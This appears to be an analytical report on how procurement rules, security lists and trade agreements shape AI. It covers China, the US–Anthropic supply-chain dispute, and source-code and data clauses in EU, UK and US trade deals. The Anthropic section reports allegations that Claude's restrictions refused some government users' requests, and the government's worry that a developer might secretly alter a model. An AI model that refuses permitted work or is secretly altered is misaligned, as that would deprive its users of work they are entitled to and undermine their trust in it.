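Since 2003 Chinese law has required public bodies to buy domestic goods and services, except those they cannot get in China on reasonable terms. Since January 2026 officials have also deducted 20 per cent from the price of a product made in China when they compare it with a foreign one. A Chinese server costing 124,000 yuan is treated as costing 99,200 and beats a foreign one costing 100,000. Foreign companies that manufacture in China can get the same deduction.

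When Chinese government bodies buy core computer equipment, security lists matter more than price. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems it judged "safe and reliable", for government bodies to buy from. All 18 processors came from Chinese companies. Applicants had to hand over design documents and code, and the centre considered how much of the design and production took place in China. Officials reportedly added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a government purchasing list in late 2025, about the time they ordered foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centres.

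Reading the code is a sensible way to look for hidden faults, but where a chip is made is weak evidence of whether it has any. The place of production does matter somewhat for supply, because Washington can order Intel, but not Huawei, to stop selling to China. Fixing every flaw in Intel's processors would not change this.

### Open preferences and safety labels

The table separates these measures by the reason that the government gives and by what a foreign supplier can do about them.

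| Measure | Stated reason | How a foreign supplier can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP (US) | Security of government data | Pass the same tests |
| "Unbiased AI" terms (US) | Truthful, neutral answers | Accept the same terms, and perhaps explain which foreign rules it follows |
| Preference for American AI (US) | Support for American industry | Develop the product in the United States |
| Model clauses (EU) | Safety and rights | Accept the same terms |
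| Ownership rule for sensitive cloud contracts (EU, proposed) | Protection from foreign governments | Sell through a European-owned company, or get its country recognised |
| Limit on Chinese medical devices (EU) | Equal access to China's market | Bid only for smaller contracts until China changes its rules |
| Price advantage (China) | Support for domestic products | Manufacture in China, or undercut Chinese rivals by more than a fifth |
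| "Safe and reliable" list (China) | Security | Hardly at all |

Taxpayers can calculate the cost of an open preference for domestic goods. Under China's 20 per cent price deduction, a buyer knows how much extra it may pay for a domestic server. A security list with no foreign products on it excludes foreign suppliers whatever they charge, and a critic who questions it can sound careless about spying. GPA members have a further reason to present a preference as a safety measure, because they may not openly favour domestic firms on covered contracts but can invoke the exceptions for safety and security.

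### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In all of these examples the buyer set the conditions, but in 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American supplier, Anthropic, that had set conditions of its own.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, a FedRAMP High authorisation and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks and attacks targets.

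In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

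Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. A formal designation followed, dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations and written the risk assessment, told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email containing a new draft contract.

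The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Both require the official in charge to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) calls using the 2010 law against an American company apparently unprecedented. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, hears challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two suits on the same day, one there and one in California.

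In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped the claim because Anthropic cannot reach, change or observe a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition, and that Hegseth had no power to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. She found no sign that anyone had considered a milder measure.

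The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

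The incidents look less serious in the California record. The refusals described there happened at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a particular use to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use. Michael's best evidence was a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception. An officer in the middle of an attack cannot depend on such a call, which is a good reason not to buy Claude for combat but does not show that Anthropic is a saboteur.

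The rulings are partly compatible. The government told the appeals court that the California decision concerned a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the two courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech and fair procedure when considering the same events.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings for the government in three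 major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law was therefore still in force going into December for the Pentagon and for contractors' work on its systems. Lin's ruling rejected the wider ban covering civilian agencies and contractors' other business. In October, Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon and called export controls, like those Anthropic faced in June, an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

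The Pentagon named a specific risk, that a model might fail during an operation, but abandoned the most alarming version of it. If the danger was a secretly altered model, the Pentagon did not treat suppliers alike, since any developer could deliver one. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer offered a milder alternative at the appeal hearing in May, which was for the Pentagon not to buy the model. The government replied in California that this would not stop a subcontractor from using Claude in something the Pentagon bought. A clause in the main contract could forbid that, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

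It is also unclear what Anthropic could have done to get the restriction lifted. The government told Lin that the company might secretly alter its model whatever its contract said, and she took this as an admission that signing would not have been enough.

The exclusion cannot have been meant to protect domestic firms from foreign ones, because Anthropic is American. But the 2018 law covers "any person", so a Japanese or European developer that enforces similar limits could also be excluded. Its government would have little ground to challenge the decision, given the GPA's security exception. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised its concerns. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". Any developer that wants military contracts now has a commercial reason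 to leave such limits out of its terms.

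## What trade agreements say about AI rules

Governments set most AI safety conditions on trade on their own, but trade agreements limit which conditions they may set. The main WTO treaties date from the 1990s and hardly mention software, so over the past decade many governments have added digital chapters to their trade deals or signed separate digital agreements. A few of these mention AI, and the rest affect it through general clauses on software, data and testing.

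Singapore has been especially active. In 2020 it signed an agreement with Australia and, separately, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with Chile and New Zealand. South Korea later joined DEPA. Singapore's *Digital Economy Agreement* with Britain (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2023) has been in force since June 2022. Its *Agreement on digital trade* with the EU (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) took effect in February 2026, according to RegFollower. The United States has recently negotiated on very different terms. In October 2025, President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed one such deal, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025).

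The table gives one example of each kind of clause that matters for AI.

| Clause | Agreement | What the governments promise |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | EU–Singapore | Not to require "the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software" as a condition of sale |
| Data localization | UK–Singapore | Not to make companies "use or locate computing facilities in that Party's territory" to do business there |
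| Foreign test results | US–Malaysia | Malaysia admits American goods that meet American rules "without additional conformity assessment requirements" |
| International standards | EU–Singapore | To encourage their standards bodies to "promote the development and use of international standards" |
| AI ethics | UK–Singapore | To "endeavour, where appropriate" to develop frameworks for "ethical, trusted, safe and responsible" AI |

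The promises on source code, data and American tests are firm. The other two only require governments to encourage something or try to do it, so a breach would be very hard to prove. DEPA's article on AI is equally weak. Members are asked to promote ethical frameworks for AI but don't have to pass or change any law. Singapore and Australia put most of their AI cooperation into a separate memorandum.

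Soft clauses can still be useful. The EU and Singapore agreed to try to share information, on request, about rules for digital services, which the TBT Agreement does not cover. They also agreed to try to cooperate on standards and foreign test results for those services.

This agreement does not meet the AI Act's requirement for letting a foreign laboratory certify products, because its article on testing names no laboratories, products or procedures. A laboratory in Singapore that wanted to certify face recognition software for Europe would need a *mutual recognition agreement*, in which each government accepts certificates from named bodies in the other country. Singapore already has a similar arrangement for the security of smart home devices, with Finland and Germany recognising its cybersecurity label. Agreement was easier there because the test is short and the officials wanted the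 same things from it.

### Data clauses and their exceptions

The agreement between the EU and Singapore forbids either side from requiring the other's companies to store data locally, unless an exception applies. It also forbids a less direct form of this requirement, in which one side lets data leave its territory only if the company uses servers certified there.

The main exception covers measures with a legitimate public policy objective. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example of such an objective, and this is the only place where the agreement mentions AI as a reason to restrict trade. A government that relies on the exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or use the measure as a disguised trade barrier, and the restriction must be no greater than necessary. These conditions are close to the tests in Article XX of GATT. The footnote establishes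 only that AI safety is a legitimate aim, so a safety measure must still meet them. For example, if Singapore's health ministry required companies to keep X-ray images on local servers to prevent leaks, it would have to explain why encrypted storage in Frankfurt was more likely to leak.

The EU has a much easier defence in the other direction. A separate article lets each side restrict transfers of personal data in whatever way it "deems appropriate", provided its law offers general ways to make transfers. X-ray images of identifiable patients are personal data, so a German hospital would follow EU privacy law much as before. The ban on localization therefore matters most for data that identify nobody, such as readings from factory machines. The ban also excludes data held for the government, so it would not stop the EU from adopting ownership rules for cloud services that hold public bodies'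 files.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the EU already has rules for data transfers and that trade agreements are the wrong place to add more (EDRi 2025). The privacy exception addresses much of this objection, but EDRi is right that trade arbitrators would decide part of the dispute, and they would treat privacy as an exception, while courts treat it as a right.

China, whose localization rules are among the strictest, has accepted a ban on localization in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement in force since 2022. The ban is much weaker than those in some other trade agreements because each government decides for itself whether its public policy makes an exception necessary.

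### Would a source-code clause stop an audit?

Governments wrote source-code clauses largely in response to demands like the one China made of its banks' suppliers in 2014. The worry now is that the same clauses will protect AI developers from legitimate inspection. For example, they might stop a German regulator from inspecting a hiring tool sold by a company in Singapore, even if the regulator suspects that the tool gives women lower scores.

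The regulator may not need the source code. It could submit 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, and compare the rankings. It could also ask for the training data and the company's own test results, which the clause does not cover. The clause probably does not cover model weights either, because programmers do not write them and the EU–Singapore agreement does not extend the term "source code" to them. The British agreement also protects an algorithm "expressed in that source code" and defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps. A developer could argue that its weights are such an algorithm, but they are stored in a separate file and are not written as steps.

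The regulator would need the code itself if, for example, it suspected that a hand-written rule lowered some scores after the model produced them. The clause forbids governments to demand code as a condition of sale or use. An order to hand over the code or withdraw the product comes close to such a condition, so the regulator has to check whether an exception applies.

The EU–Singapore exception is wide. Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies keep their right to require source code, before or after sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate aim. A footnote includes private bodies that use powers a government has delegated to them, which should cover the notified bodies that assess some AI products. The only practical condition is that they protect the code from leaks. The German regulator could therefore demand the code, as could a notified body that needed it before approving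 a product.

EDRi disagrees, arguing in *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* that the exceptions remain subject to trade proportionality tests, which "could make oversight difficult or even impossible." BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, also warns in *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that the deal could limit enforcement of the AI Act.

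The text doesn't fully support EDRi's objection. The exception for regulators contains no proportionality test, although the exception for competition remedies and the article on data do. But another paragraph says that the agreement's general exceptions, which include such tests, "may apply" to certification procedures. A developer's lawyer could argue that this paragraph would be unnecessary if certifiers were already exempt. EDRi's objection is stronger for people outside government. The exception gives a trade union or university no right to see the code of a hiring tool, and a law that granted this right as a condition of sale could break the agreement.

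The American agreement with Malaysia leaves a regulator much less room.

| | EU–Singapore | UK–Singapore | US–Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments bound | Both | Both | Malaysia |
| What they may not demand | Source code | Source code and algorithms in it | Source code, technology or "other proprietary knowledge" |
| Who may still see source code | Regulators, police, courts, testing bodies | Regulators, courts, designated testing bodies | Regulators and courts |
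| For what purpose | Enforcing the law, before or after sale | Investigations and inspections, or checking compliance with standards | A "specific" investigation, inspection or examination |

If an American X-ray system missed a series of tumours, Malaysia's regulator could open an investigation and ask for the source code under an exception in the country's trade deal with the United States. It would have a weaker case for asking every applicant for code before approval, because a routine demand is hard to call specific, as the exception requires. It could not use the exception to pass the code to a private laboratory. Weights and training data would be harder to obtain. They could easily count as "other proprietary knowledge", which the deal protects, but the exception covers only source code and algorithms, so read literally, the deal protects an American company's weights from a Malaysian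 investigator better than its code.

Malaysia could answer that the agreement recognises its rights under the WTO treaties to pursue public policy objectives. It could also test the system on Malaysian images without asking for any secrets. But even that may be difficult if American scanners count as goods under the agreement, because Malaysia must let in goods that satisfy American rules without further conformity assessment. This would rightly spare a manufacturer a second €1 million test for the same faults, but it would apparently also rule out the €100,000 test on local images, which might find new ones.

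### America changes its mind

For years the United States promoted bans on data localization and on forced disclosure of source code. It put both bans into its 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada and proposed similar rules in e-commerce talks among a group of WTO members. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for those proposals, saying that many countries, including the United States, were still deciding how to regulate data and source code and that trade rules might get in the way. Business groups and some senators protested that China would benefit.

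The administration's caution was reasonable. The agreement with Mexico and Canada allows access to algorithms only for a "specific" investigation or examination, so, like the Malaysian deal, it leaves doubt about whether it permits routine audits. Congress was debating AI laws that might have required such audits, and a treaty would have given companies an argument against them.

The Trump administration has avoided that difficulty by binding only its trading partner. Malaysia promises not to demand American companies' secrets, but the United States makes no matching promise to Malaysian companies. The United States can therefore require audits of foreign AI, while Malaysia gives up part of its power to do the same.

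The WTO group finished a narrower text in 2024, which the United States did not endorse. It covers electronic payments, consumer protection, data protection and paperless trade, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). It leaves out the disputed clauses on source code and data flows and has no chapter on AI.

When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the text did not get the agreement of all WTO members, which it needed to be added to the organization's rulebook. Instead, 66 members that account for about 70 per cent of world trade decided to apply it among themselves for the time being.

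The WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference ended without extending the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, so the ban lapsed. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had accepted an extension to the end of 2030, and blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking it. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reports more neutrally that members could not agree on how long an extension should last. IISD, a research institute that follows the talks, adds that members had tied adoption of a WTO reform plan to the extension, so the plan stalled too.

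A government may now be able to charge a tariff when a company downloads a foreign model. The tariff would raise money or protect local developers, but it would not make the model safer. Countries with digital trade agreements still ban these tariffs between themselves, and the US deal with Malaysia also includes a ban.

### Deals under tariff threats

In April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world and invited governments to negotiate lower ones. Malaysia's trade ministry said its deal was a measured response to the tariffs and that it protects jobs and fully safeguards the country's sovereignty, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025).

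The main text of the US-Malaysia trade agreement mentions no AI rules, but several of its obligations could shape them. Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from undermining them. If American officials changed the chip rules, Malaysia would have to follow, although it had no say in them. If the United States restricts imports of goods or services from a third country for economic or security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree a timetable for one. An American ban on a Chinese chatbot could therefore lead to a Malaysian ban, even if Malaysia's regulator had examined the chatbot and found nothing wrong.

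Malaysia must also consult the United States before it signs a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests." Their agreement does not define those interests. A deal between Malaysia and the EU to recognise European AI certificates might jeopardize them if American developers lost sales as a result.

In return, the United States "may" consider Malaysia's cooperation when it applies its own export controls. It was not required to do so in November 2026, when BIS put Malaysia on the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. The deal takes effect 60 days after both governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, or on a date they choose.

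In early 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law did not give the president power to impose the tariffs behind such deals. The US Trade Representative then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the office investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. The first group of investigations concerns excess factory capacity and covers 16 economies, including China, the EU, Singapore and Malaysia, which had already signed a deal, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). In November the office found against 14 economies and proposed action, according to USTR (2026).

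The EU reached a trade deal with the United States in July 2025 in Turnberry, Scotland. In a joint statement that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Once the requirements were in place, the United States would try to make the exports easier. Of the two EU plans, only the security requirements address the real risk of diversion.

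The statement does not name the AI Act, but it commits both sides to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers", which is vague enough to cover almost any digital law that one side dislikes. The United States has already relied on another vague EU pledge, that the EU's laws on companies' responsibility for their supply chains would not hamper transatlantic trade. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that the United States cited this pledge in August 2026 when it urged the EU to ease those laws.

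Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries that had digital taxes or rules for online platforms. A digital tax doesn't make chips more dangerous in the country that imposes it, so he was threatening to use a security control to win a commercial dispute. That makes it harder to believe officials when they say that other chip limits are only about security.

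Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications abroad. The packages must comply with export controls, and buyers may get help with financing. The order does not name any foreign AI law, but it directs officials to analyse regulations that could hold back American products and to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules. Technology agreements that the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea later that year also use "pro-innovation" to describe AI policy. These documents come closest to addressing AI rules directly, though they do not specify which safety requirements a "pro-innovation" country would drop.

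### The threat to European digital law

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms. It found that Google had steered users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The next day Trump said the United States would open a Section 301 investigation into the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had meanwhile complained about two other DMA actions, on Android and on Google Search. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) calls them a risk to users' privacy and security and "a de facto forced technology transfer".

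When the Commission opened those two actions in January 2026, it wanted rival AI assistants to get the same access to Android features as Google's Gemini, and it was considering whether AI chatbots should be able to obtain Google's search data. The aim is competition, not safety. The security argument came from the American government, which used it against a European rule that would help smaller firms, some of them American.

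The AI Act has been a minor target so far. Members of Congress who asked for a Section 301 case pointed to the DMA and the Digital Services Act, a law on harmful online content, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) also concentrates on the DMA, although the same think tank has criticised the AI Act's costs. One reason may be that the EU has already fined American companies billions under its competition rules, while nobody has yet paid a fine under the AI Act.

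AI companies could still be hurt by the dispute. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named European firms that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market, and mentioned possible fees or restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French AI developer Mistral among the firms named, though the complaint was not about Mistral's own products.

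The dispute was still open at the start of December 2026. Greer joined EU trade ministers by video on 30 November to discuss EU-US trade, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Nilsson (2026), in *USA hotar EU-handeln igen*, reported a new American threat the next day and complained that Trump tries to stop Europe from selling while overlooking advanced American chips that reach a Chinese spy.

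### Did pressure delay the AI Act?

Greer told Congress in April 2026 that draft Section 301 actions against the EU, Australia and South Korea were meant to produce "outcomes", not tariffs for their own sake. As an example, he said France had held off raising its digital services tax to 6 per cent (Korea Times, 2026). In a clearer case, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax in June 2025, and two days later Canada dropped the tax so that talks could resume. If threats can remove a tax, they might also weaken a good safety law, and the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules may be an example.

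Some evidence is consistent with American pressure having influenced the Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In November the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration. Five days after the Commission proposed the delay, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that lower steel tariffs depended on a more balanced approach to digital rules.

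But the EU had strong reasons of its own, above all the late standards. Europeans also objected to the burden of the rules without prompting from Washington. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, Airbus, Mistral and others did so a month later, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, followed in September. The American and European pressure came in the same months, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

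The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives. The American letter had attacked the rules for general-purpose models, most of whose developers are American. Those rules took effect on schedule, as did the Commission's power to fine the developers. The postponed rules cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools and medical software, which many European companies make. If the EU had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would probably have delayed the general-purpose rules instead. American companies did gain from the delay, since they sell high-risk systems too, and the threat of tariffs may have made some governments more willing to vote for it.

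The Google fine also suggests that the EU can resist American pressure, at least in part. The Commission imposed it after a year of threats, though the fine was well under 1 per cent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company and the legal maximum is 10 per cent. In August the EU publicly pushed back against renewed American pressure, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

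Smaller countries are less able to refuse American trade demands. The EU can threaten retaliatory tariffs on imports to its market of 450 million people, while Malaysia agreed to accept American tests and follow American export controls in exchange for a lower tariff that a court later struck down. Pressure on smaller countries may also be harder to see. A health ministry that expects a tariff dispute over a test on local X-ray images can decide not to propose the test, so there is no delayed law to cite as evidence.
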